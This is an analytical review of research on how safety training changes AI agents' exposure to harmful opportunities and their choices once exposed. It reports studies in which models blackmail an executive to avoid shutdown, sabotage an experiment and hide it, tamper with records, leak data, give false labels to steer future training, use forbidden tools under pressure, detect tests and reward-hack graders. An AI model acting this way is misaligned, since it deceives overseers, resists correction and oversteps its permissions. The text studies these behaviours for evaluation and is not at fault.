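Both kinds of credit produce the same gradients on average, so the whole-episode score can be misleading here only when there are too few episodes. In nine out of ten episodes in which the agent enters, whole-episode credit rewards it for entering, and the rare incidents have to outweigh those rewards.

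GRPO can make the problem worse. At an incident rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no incident, and in those groups the attempts that entered get the highest rewards. The original form of GRPO also divides each attempt's credit by the spread of rewards in its group. If one attempt enters and the other seven stay out, the one that entered gets a credit of about +2.6 if it was harmless and about −2.6 if it was harmful, however large the penalty d is. Harmless entries are nine times as common as harmful ones, so with these numbers GRPO would on balance teach the agent to enter more often, while still teaching it to decline the harmful action.

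The order of learning also matters. If the agent learns avoidance first and q falls to 0.04, the gradient on the harmful choice shrinks from −0.09 to −0.018, because the agent seldom meets the opportunity and gets little practice at declining it. If training ends at this point, p will have barely changed. If the agent learns restraint first and p falls to 0.02, the expected penalty pd equals the gain v, and the reward no longer favours avoiding the situation. If p falls further, the reward favours entering it.

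The agent can also pass through both phases. If training follows the two gradients together in small steps from the starting values, p reaches 2% when q has fallen to about 10%. After that, q rises again, so how much of the improvement looks like avoidance depends on when the developer stops training.

The model's biggest omission is generalisation between situations. It gives entry and choice separate logits, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every step. Penalising a database login might make the agent warier of the password, the settings file, settings files in other projects, or databases in general. The model also counts staying out as one outcome, whether the agent found a better route or abandoned the job. Finally, it assumes that the grader catches every incident, but a grader that misses half of them halves the expected penalty.

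### Grading the request

In refusal training, the grader decides whether a request is acceptable and rewards the model for complying or declining accordingly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this method with two prompts requesting the same information about igniting a compound used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one phrased as a technical calculation and refused the blunter one.

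When an agent is asked to fix a failing test, the request is acceptable and the harmful option appears only later, so refusal training may have little effect. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with AgentAlign, a method that trains agents against harmful tool use. They measured the results on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks, and on 544 legitimate tasks of their own. Each legitimate task came with six tools, any of which could finish it. Three were narrow, and three granted more access than the task needed. The narrow tools failed on the first call with a temporary error.

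| | Harm score on malicious tasks | Refusals of malicious tasks | Unnecessary use of a high-access tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, before → after | 67.4% → 10.5% | 0% → 79.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | 41.9% → 6.7% | 21.6% → 85.8% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Both models learned to turn down malicious tasks, but Qwen became more likely to use excessive access during legitimate ones. The test covered only one training method on two small models, so other refusal training might carry over better. Still, the before-and-after results are direct evidence that harm can fall sharply on one kind of task without falling on another.

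### Grading the output

Yuan and colleagues describe *safe-completion* training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. A model first learns from examples to answer fully, to give only safe general guidance, or to refuse and suggest an alternative. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward for each response is the product of its safety and helpfulness scores, both from 0 to 1. A severe safety violation gets zero reward, however helpful the response is. A bare refusal also gets little reward, so the model does best by giving as much help as the safety policy allows.

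The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence about the method. In the controlled pair, tested on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, safe-completion training improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference to safety on benign and malicious prompts. It also made safe responses to malicious prompts more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones.

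Averages over safe responses have the same flaw as comparisons of p, because training affects which responses are included. A human evaluation avoids this problem because reviewers compared both models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts, whether or not the responses were safe. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of responses safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They judged the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training response more helpful in 30%.

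The unsafe responses also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders placed 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses in the moderate or high harm categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The study tested chat models, which can give a harmful answer as soon as they read the prompt. It therefore resembles a fixed-opportunity test and bears on p, but it doesn't measure how an agent comes upon opportunities. The reward also depends only on the prompt and the final response. If developers applied it unchanged to an agent, the agent could log in to the production database, fix the test and still earn the full reward for a polite and accurate closing message.

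Good conduct in chat may not carry over to tool use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models in a simulated financial system with and without working tools, under the same prompts and rules. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them once they could carry out transactions.

### Grading the act

Based on tests on 2,787 task families, *AgentBoundary* (2026) concludes that agents must consider what their actions will do as well as how a request looks. Several training methods from 2026 grade actions directly, though many still combine the grades into one score per episode.

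*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness, then uses a weighted average of the four scores as the reward for GRPO training. This cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward, which on harmful requests gave credit only for refusing and calling no tools, cut it to 24.2%. The more detailed scoring evidently helped, but every token in an episode receives the same combined credit, so the reward doesn't target any particular step.

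In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) let the agent run a written safety check before any action and made refusal one of its tools. A language model compares pairs of whole episodes and picks the safer one. This comparison is meant to distinguish refusing early from refusing only after the agent has opened a sensitive page or followed a planted instruction, a difference that scoring each episode separately tended to miss. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks with pairwise comparison, against 79% with separate scores.

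A judge that favours early refusal rewards a lower q, so it may rank an agent that opens the settings file and then shows restraint below one that stopped sooner. Stopping early is right for a malicious task, but it becomes task avoidance if the habit spreads to legitimate tasks.

To reduce excessive access, Yang and colleagues instead propose rewarding the agent for taking a better route. It gets 1 for finishing with narrow tools alone, 0.3 for using a high-access tool after trying all the narrow ones, and −1 for using one sooner. Most other outcomes earn 0.1, so giving up earns much less than finishing safely. After training on example episodes and then with GRPO, Qwen3-8B used a high-access tool unnecessarily in 27% of tasks, down from 64.9%. Part of this gain may be a learned habit of retrying, because the test used different tasks from the training but the same pattern of errors, in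 which a narrow tool fails once and then works.

Whether this result concerns q or p depends on what counts as harm. If using the high-access tool is itself the harm, the agent has the opportunity from the start and has learned restraint. If the harm is something that the extra access makes possible, such as exposing other people's email, the agent has learned route avoidance. The study doesn't show what the agent would do if it had that access.

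*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to grading single steps. The researchers trained agents that search for information before answering, which can assemble a harmful answer from innocent-looking searches. They generated episodes that ended in harmful answers and found the first risky step in each. They then prompted the model to write a safer alternative to that step, and did the same for later risky steps and the final answer. Preference training compared each risky action with its safer alternative at the same point in the episode, so it targeted that specific decision.

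After training, the Qwen2.5-7B agent's rate of harmful responses fell from 52.1% to 18%, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. On one set, the average number of steps per episode fell from 4.99 to 2.58, which reduced the agent's exposure to unsafe material. The trained agent also gave a higher share of safe responses whether it had made no searches, only safe searches or at least one harmful search. Training therefore seems to have changed both the agent's exposure and its choices. The evidence that its choices changed is weaker than it looks, because training also affected which episodes fell into each of these three groups.

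A comparison version trained only on final-answer preferences and ordinary question-answering data still cut the number of steps to 3.77. Training on the last step may have also changed earlier steps, an effect the two-step model can't represent. The ordinary data could also have shortened the searches.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that training a model to behave in opposite ways at two stages required rewarding each stage separately. They rewarded a small chat model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for then giving a safe answer, hoping it would refuse fewer harmless requests. When both rewards applied to all the text, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text made training stable. For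 an agent, the equivalent would be teaching restraint without discouraging it from reading files it needs.

Step-level feedback can also come from outside the agent. *ToolSafe* (2026) trains a separate guard model to rate proposed tool calls before they run, and the agent can use its feedback. Such a guard can prevent incidents without changing the agent's own q or p, so the protection may disappear when an operator removes the guard. *SafeEvolve* (2026) revises both the model and the software around it. Running the old model in the new software would show how much of any improvement came from the software.

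### What each method predicts

The table gives hypotheses for an agent on legitimate tasks, assuming that lessons stay close to what the developers graded.

| What developers grade | Expected effect on q | Expected effect on p |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Little, unless the agent starts refusing legitimate tasks | Little |
| The final output | Little | Lower for harmful text, little change for harm done through tools |
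| The whole episode, with a penalty for incidents | Lower at first if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from entering, and possibly higher again later | Lower, but more slowly once opportunities are rare |
| The whole episode, with a preference for stopping early | Lower, partly through task avoidance | Uncertain, because the agent gets less practice at declining |
| The route | Lower, with tasks still finished | Little once the agent has the extra access |
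| The first risky step | Lower | Little |
| The final harmful step | Little | Lower |

A handover test can check these predictions. In this test, an agent trained on routes takes over once the old agent has the production password. If the new agent uses the password as often as the old one did, the training taught it only which route to take. If it declines more often, the training also affected what it chooses to do once it has the password. Training on ethical reasoning might have this broader effect, since the same reasons apply at many steps.

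The reverse test is to train an agent only on final choices, using saved situations in which the password is already visible, and then give it complete tasks. If q fell while the agent still finished as many tasks, that would show that learning to decline the password had also made the agent less likely to reach situations where it is visible.

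## Evidence on the choice when an opportunity is present

A fixed-opportunity test gives every agent the same opportunity to do harm in every episode, so q is 100% and the incident rate equals p for that situation. If the rate falls after safety training, it can't be because the agent met fewer opportunities.

For the same reason, the result gives no information about q. Suppose two agents each take the harmful action in 1% of test episodes. In ordinary work, one reads only the files it needs and meets an opportunity in 2% of episodes, while the other searches the whole disk and meets one in 60%. If p stayed at 1%, their incident rates would be 0.02% and 0.6%, a thirtyfold difference. But p might also differ in ordinary work, because the opportunities an agent finds may be more or less tempting than those an evaluator plants.

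The test must also compare the same model before and after safety training to isolate the training's effect. Most published tests compare finished models from different developers, which also differ in size, data and skill. The most useful exception comes from Anthropic and arose from an earlier test in which its Claude models did badly.

### The 2025 blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model played an email assistant called Alex, and its prompt contained the company's emails. From these, Alex could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Alex could send emails without approval, so it had an opportunity to blackmail him. The researchers wrote the other emails to make blackmail look like the only way to prevent the shutdown, since colleagues had already failed to change the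 executive's mind and the chief executive was out of reach.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%, with 100 runs per model. In these runs, the model faced replacement and had an assigned goal, serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. When the researchers removed the goal conflict but kept the threat of replacement, the rate was 86% for Opus 4, 25% for Sonnet 4 and zero for GPT-4.1. With neither the conflict nor the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate therefore ranged from 0 to 80% across variants of a single story.

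Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when its instructions explicitly told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of such misbehavior outside of tests. But the tests gave the company a fixed set of opportunities for misbehavior that it could use to test new training.

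### One model, several kinds of training

In the main experiments of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different datasets and tested each version in the same three kinds of scenario. The model could blackmail someone in the first, sabotage research in the second, and frame someone for a crime in the third. The score is the average rate of harmful choices across the three.

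| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, agent declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, agent declines and explains its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

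The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. They sampled responses to these scenarios and trained on about 10,000 in which the AI declined. Although the scenarios closely resembled the tests, this training only cut the rate from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses under an extra instruction, such as to defer to human judgement or to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, while the earlier ones tended to ignore the harmful option. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI declined in every example in both datasets, so the improvement came from how it responded, not what it chose. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples per dataset gave similar results.

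The "difficult advice" data was quite different from the tests. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. The rewrite accounted for most of the difference, since the rate was 19% without it.

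Published accounts give different figures for this dataset. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, says the advice data achieved "the same improvement". The last result it gives before that is 3%, and it omits the 1% result. But both versions say the advice data was 28 times more efficient, which fits a comparison between 3 million tokens and 85 million. The longer version also says the rewrite produced a 19-fold reduction from 19%. Both calculations suggest about 1%, which the longer version's introduction rounds down to zero.

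Because the evaluators planted the opportunities, the fall from 22% to about 1% is a fall in p for those scenarios. The weaker datasets serve as controls for the effect of further training itself. The filtered scenarios lowered Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior by only 7 percentage points and the unrevised advice by only 3, which suggests that further training alone doesn't explain the larger fall.

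Kutasov and colleagues also quote part of a response from the advice-trained model in the blackmail scenario. The model considers using the affair, rejects it as a betrayal of basic ethics, weighs four alternatives and decides to carry on with its email duties. In that run, it noticed the opportunity and declined it. A single transcript can't show how common this was, and the model's stated reasons may not be the real reasons for its choice.

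The researchers think Claude 4 misbehaved largely because nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats without tools, which left it unprepared to act as an agent. The advice data also consists of chats without tools, so its success is surprising. Apparently a chat dataset can improve an agent's choices if it teaches reasons that apply to both settings, although the researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

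Other experiments used different starting points, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In one, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which concerned the test scenarios. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without this material. In another, they added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety exercises, and the model's test scores improved somewhat faster during training. They also gave several versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the versions that had behaved better beforehand continued to behave better than the others.

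Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning a blackmail rate of zero. Unlike the table, this compares different models. Anthropic changed several parts of its training between them, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single dataset. It trained only two released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the tests, so their zeros are the least informative. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The zeros from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence that the improvement extends beyond the training examples. But with the 100 runs per model used in 2025, a model that scored zero could still have a true blackmail rate of about 3%.

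### New dilemmas in 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in four new kinds of scenario. In three of them, the researchers ran each agent 20 times, with a second model playing the agent's colleagues or user and reacting to what the agent did.

In one test scenario, an agent works for a fictional research team that plans to remove part of another AI's ability to report on itself. The team has already overruled the agent's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them, for example by replacing the key data with zeros and then reporting success. The Claude models also blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they never hid this and told the team afterwards. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11, Opus 4.5 in 8, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2.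 All five scored perfectly on the blackmail test, so a perfect score there doesn't rule out other unauthorised actions.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks the agent to remove a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself from the company's records. Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs, the other Claude models in 0 to 3, and DeepSeek V4 in all 20.

Another scenario gives the agent evidence that its employer is publishing a misleading safety result. The researchers counted runs in which the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company. Opus 4.7 did this in 3 of 20 runs, and no other model did it more than once. Opus 4.5's count was zero, but in a separate run, after its email to outside auditors was blocked, it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted the message that she posted. The count excludes this kind of help, which the researchers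 had no reliable automated judge to detect.

These rates depend on more than p because, as in ordinary work, an agent's own conduct partly determines which opportunities it meets. For example, an agent that objects early in a long simulated conversation may never receive the later request to alter a record.

The remaining scenario avoids this problem because the agent makes a single decision about a fixed text. The agent reads a transcript in which another AI refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and must label whether that AI complied. The correct label is always "non-compliant". The prompt adds that developers will use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls, and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt instead said that developers would train against transcripts labelled "compliant", the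 error rates on the same transcripts fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The models evidently chose labels partly for their consequences.

Refusing would have been acceptable, and the researchers also tested an explicit option to decline. With that option, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 4.4% of calls, Opus 4.8 in 16.7% and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. Without it, defining compliance more strictly also cut Mythos Preview's error rate, from 85.6% to 6.7%.

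The models often defended their false labels on moral grounds. Training on ethical reasons should discourage blackmail, which few moral arguments support, but these defences suggest it might do less when the agent thinks an unauthorised action is right. Lynch and colleagues didn't compare models with and without this training, so this remains a hypothesis.

Their results also can't show how much training improved p in the new scenarios, because the researchers tested only finished models. The results don't support a ranking of developers either, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models. They also chose the labelling transcripts from refusals by Claude, on issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A direct test of the training would run the original Sonnet 4 and the advice-trained version through the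 same new scenarios.

### A safe tool that never works

Kutasov and colleagues varied the training and kept the situations the same. In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues instead compared how 12 finished models behaved as the situation grew harder. Their results therefore show how p depends on circumstances, but not how much of any model's score is due to safety training.

The benchmark has 5,874 tasks, made by combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses or threats to replace the agent. The scenarios involve cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. The safe tool keeps returning errors, and the agent learns that they come from the system behind the tool, so changing its request won't help. The agent must then either use the forbidden tool or leave the task unfinished.

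On average, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. When asked directly, the same models identified the tool as off limits in over 99% of scenarios, so a failure to recognize the rule doesn't explain their choices.

Part of the increase may come from repetition. The rate without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the rate under pressure covers that round and up to 12 more, each with a stronger message. A scenario counts as harmful under pressure if the agent uses the forbidden tool in any round. GPT-4o used it in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure and 46.1% under pressure. If its chance of using the tool had stayed at 4.7% in each of 13 independent rounds, it would have used it at least once in about 46% of scenarios.

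This calculation gives an upper limit on what repetition alone could produce, because an agent that resists in one round will often resist in the next for the same reasons. In at least one model, repetition can't explain the whole increase. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%, but 13 rounds at a constant 3.7% would give at most 39%. Its p must have risen as the pressure and failed attempts accumulated.

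Agents could also declare that they were giving up and move to the next round. They did so in 20.4% of rounds on average, and GPT-4o did so in 52.1%. Giving up is the right response here because the safe tool never works. But an agent that gave up just as readily when a second attempt would have succeeded would score the same on this test, so a low score doesn't show that the agent can tell whether retrying would work.

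The effect of renaming the harmful tool is easier to interpret, because the number of rounds stays the same. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) gives harmful tools harmless-sounding names, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", and leaves the warnings unchanged. With the new names, average use of the harmful tool under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 12.2% to 47.1%, while the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already used the tool in most scenarios, hardly changed.

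Much of the restraint in some models therefore depends on alarming words. This also affects before-and-after tests of training. If a developer taught an agent to avoid tools with names like "force_privilege_escalation" and then tested it on tools with similar names, p would appear to fall a long way. Retesting with the same tools under ordinary names would show how much of that fall came from the agent understanding what the tools do.

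### Measuring what changes the choice

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, varied the situation more systematically. They built 11 simulated environments, each with a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, an AI assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the AI. They varied 12 factors independently across these environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

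Six factors were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the AI's goals. They included a threat of replacement, a conflict of goals and the likelihood of human review. The non-strategic factors included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. The two groups explained roughly equal amounts of the models' behaviour. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with those of the people around it, had the most consistent effects. When either had a large effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time.

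The researchers argue for studying such changes because an absolute rate depends heavily on how the evaluator built the test. If a model resists shutdown in 30% of runs, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the evaluator may have found a prompt that could push it into almost anything. Removing the threat and nothing else helps to distinguish these explanations, because only a tendency towards self-preservation gives a particular reason to expect the model to resist less.

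The same method can help show whether a model that rarely interferes with its shutdown cares less about preserving itself or is only reluctant to meddle with procedures. The researchers suggest comparing situations where interference could prevent the shutdown with situations where it couldn't. If the model interferes more when it could succeed, that is evidence that it cares about preserving itself, because a general reluctance to meddle wouldn't lead us to expect such a difference.

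When they varied whether misbehaviour would achieve anything, the effects were small. They take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, but caution that the models may not have noticed the difference because the wording was often subtle. Lynch and colleagues stated the consequence outright in their labelling experiment, and there it had a large effect on Claude models.

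Even a large relative effect may have an innocent explanation. In one environment, the Claude 4.5 models almost never misbehaved unless there was a conflict of goals. The misbehaviour was failing to send an urgent email, and the models often held the email back to ask the user for clarification. Järviniemi and colleagues think caution may explain the change, even though it looks like an AI acting on its own agenda.

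An operator still needs absolute rates, because the expected number of incidents depends on q times p. Relative rates are more useful for finding out why p changed. The UK researchers varied only the situation, but an evaluator could also vary safety training to test whether it makes an agent less sensitive to threats or only lowers its score in familiar settings.

Their warning about circular analysis, or drawing comparisons from a test that was revised until it produced harm, also applies to Anthropic's blackmail figures. Such revisions favor details that happen to affect the models used in revising the test, so a later model would probably score lower even if it were just as prone to harm in general. Anthropic refined the scenario against Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, so part of the drop from Opus 4's 96% to zero may come from this selection. Selection is unlikely to explain most of the drop,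 because the same prompts also produced blackmail rates of around 80% in GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers had not used to refine the scenario. The controls in the Sonnet 4 experiments also help guard against this bias, since all the retrained versions faced the same tests and only some improved much.

### Why a score might be near zero

An agent may score near zero because it has learned restraint that carries over to other situations, because it recognised the test, or because it learned how to behave in one familiar scenario. These explanations predict different behaviour in real use, and more than one can be true of the same agent.

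Anthropic has treated test recognition as a serious problem. It withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios from the system card released with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage that Willison reproduces on his blog, it did so because the model often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the tests in other runs without saying so. The company didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Haiku 4.5 is also the first model in Anthropic's run of perfect scores.

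In one experiment in its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it called the situation real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Opus 4's own answers determined which group each run fell into, and the reasoning that led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that believing it was being tested made Opus 4 blackmail less often.

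Changing the model's internal state gives better evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is about internal representations of concepts that a model can put into words and reason with. Anthropic's researchers suppressed representations of concepts such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" while a model faced the blackmail scenario. According to a passage Zvi quotes in *No Space Like J-Space*, this cut the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

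Recognition therefore accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's perfect score. But with recognition suppressed, it still refrained from blackmail in about 93% of runs, whereas Sonnet 4, without suppression, refrained in only 21% of runs of the main 2025 scenario. If the two versions of the test are comparable, most of the difference between the models doesn't depend on the kind of recognition that the researchers suppressed. This doesn't show general restraint, because Sonnet 4.5's training included similar scenarios and it may have learned only how to behave in that particular story.

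The suppression may also have been incomplete. *No Space Like J-Space* suggests that a model could react automatically to the feel of a test without explicitly thinking that it is being tested. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test even when the model doesn't say so. The researchers trained models to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program handles, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning to remove every detected mention of being tested. The models still added type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the researchers deliberately trained this difference into the models, the experiment doesn't show how often unexpressed recognition affects behaviour in released models.

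Other results suggest that agents don't always recognize a test, and that recognizing one doesn't always make them behave well. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys models with publicly available weights in agentic misalignment scenarios, and most of them almost never said that they were being tested. Recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surroundings were. Removing instructions that prompted the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated it, even in capable models. In the sabotage scenario from summer 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It still covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs, and did so in 4 of the other 8. The score of an agent that suspects a test may therefore overstate or understate the harm it would do elsewhere.

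Evaluators can't easily solve the problem by removing whatever looks artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found that recent Claude models most often said they recognized a test, but had trouble predicting which features would raise the rate. Conflicts and threats that the prompts discussed at length had smaller effects than the researchers expected, and subtle changes to oversight had effects of about the same size.

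An experiment with Sonnet 4 gives stronger evidence against the possibility that a model has learned only one familiar story. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced experimental models' misconduct on those tests, but not in Anthropic's broader automated assessment. The version of Sonnet 4 trained on difficult advice did best overall on misconduct in an older form of that assessment, although its training examples never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Anthropic also finished Sonnet 4's initial training before publishing the blackmail scenario, so that training can't have included accounts of it. Later models may have been trained on such accounts, which is another reason to give their perfect scores less weight than this experiment.

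The advice-trained Sonnet 4 is thus the best evidence so far that safety training can lower p beyond the situations it covers. The main doubt is still that training on ethical dilemmas could also have made the model quicker to suspect a test. Researchers could check this by rerunning the tests while suppressing test recognition in both the original and the advice-trained model. If the original still chose harm much more often, test recognition would be unlikely to explain the difference.

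## Evidence on how agents come upon opportunities

Fixed-opportunity tests don't measure how often agents find or create opportunities in ordinary work. None of the studies below measures that rate, q, in the same agent before and after safety training. In the closest result, Shen and colleagues' training roughly halved the number of steps a search agent took on one set of harmful requests. Fewer steps probably meant fewer opportunities, but counting steps doesn't measure the rate of opportunities, and the requests were malicious from the start.

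Research on *reward hacking* is more informative about how agents search for opportunities. An agent reward-hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing the task, for example by copying answers from a file that the grader uses. It usually has to find the weakness in the grading on its own, which a fixed-opportunity test doesn't require.

### The stages of an exploit

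An agent can pass through four stages on the way to an incident. It searches, perhaps by listing folders or reading the grading script. It finds an enabling condition, meaning a feature of the environment that makes the harmful action possible, such as a readable answer file. It then attempts the action, and the attempt succeeds or fails. If agents find enabling conditions only by searching, then:

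Pr(success) = Pr(search) × Pr(find | search) × Pr(attempt | find) × Pr(success | attempt)

The first two factors multiply to give q, and the third is p, provided that what the agent found actually lets it carry out the action.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) recorded these stages in agent runs from three public benchmarks. For each exploit, annotators noted the condition that made it possible and the points at which the agent began looking around, prepared, first attempted the exploit and first succeeded. Three people independently reviewed every run. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success, among exploits that succeeded, came at 76%. Agents typically began looking around early and did legitimate work before attempting an exploit.

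The enabling conditions usually existed before the agent started. Among the cases that the annotators could classify, the most common condition was a file or setting that the grader relied on and the agent could change. Others included reference answers that the agent could read and weak criteria for success. The annotators couldn't classify 43% of cases, and in about half of those the agent relied on a weakness that it wrongly believed the grader had. An evaluator who inferred opportunities from attempts would therefore overestimate q.

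A more serious problem for estimating p is that the annotators marked stages only in runs that contained reward hacking. If an agent looked through the same folders, noticed the answer file and went back to work, its search isn't in the data. The study therefore shows what came before exploits, but not how often searching led to one.

In a task about matching telecoms records, one agent worked out the matches from the data it was given. Another found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. Both received the full reward. The first agent may have found the answers and ignored them, or it may never have looked for them.

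Zheng and colleagues also built software to distinguish a task that exposes a weakness from a run that exploits it. The software uses records from the system running the test, such as which files reached the grader. In tests, it classified 126 of 144 runs, 96% of them correctly. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the final result was right 36% of the time. But the software gives the same label to an agent that noticed the weakness and declined to use it as to one that never noticed it. To separate q from p, an evaluator therefore also needs to know what the agent had seen.

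### Why 69% and 13.8% are not rival estimates

Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs they studied (69%). In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found an exploit-like action in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. The difference is weak evidence of which agents or tasks were worse, because the two teams chose their runs in different ways.

Zheng and colleagues started with more than 31,000 public runs and kept a small set with complete records, including both exploits that people had deliberately elicited and ones that arose naturally. From one benchmark, SkillsBench, they kept 55 of 23,648 runs, and 48 of the 55 contained reward hacking. That is 87% of the selected runs but 0.2% of all the runs. Neither percentage is the benchmark's true rate, because the selection wasn't random and the remaining runs may also contain exploits. Researchers can use the collection to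 study how exploits unfold, but not to estimate how common they are.

Desai and colleagues instead ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 tasks, five times each, and audited all 1,300 runs, so their 13.8% is a rate, though only for those agents on those tasks. Agents had between two and ten hours for each task, such as building a C compiler or rewriting a large program in another language. Before accepting a task, the researchers had an adversarial agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they fixed the weaknesses it found. The benchmark therefore offered fewer easy exploits than an unscreened one would have.

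A language model read each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had taken an exploit-like action, such as probing the grader, reading a solution file or drafting a way around the checks. A score of at least 0.85, which 132 runs (10.2%) received, meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. None of these runs earned a reward, because the benchmark's defences caught every bypass the audit found. The audit could miss exploits that left no trace, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds.

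About 179 runs contained an exploit-like action, and roughly 74% of these agents went on to submit a bypass. That share is not the same as p, because an agent that noticed a weakness and ignored it would count as honest and not appear among the 179. The lower threshold also combines searching with attempting, since probing the grader and drafting a bypass both qualify. An agent could therefore enter the group by writing a bypass without searching first.

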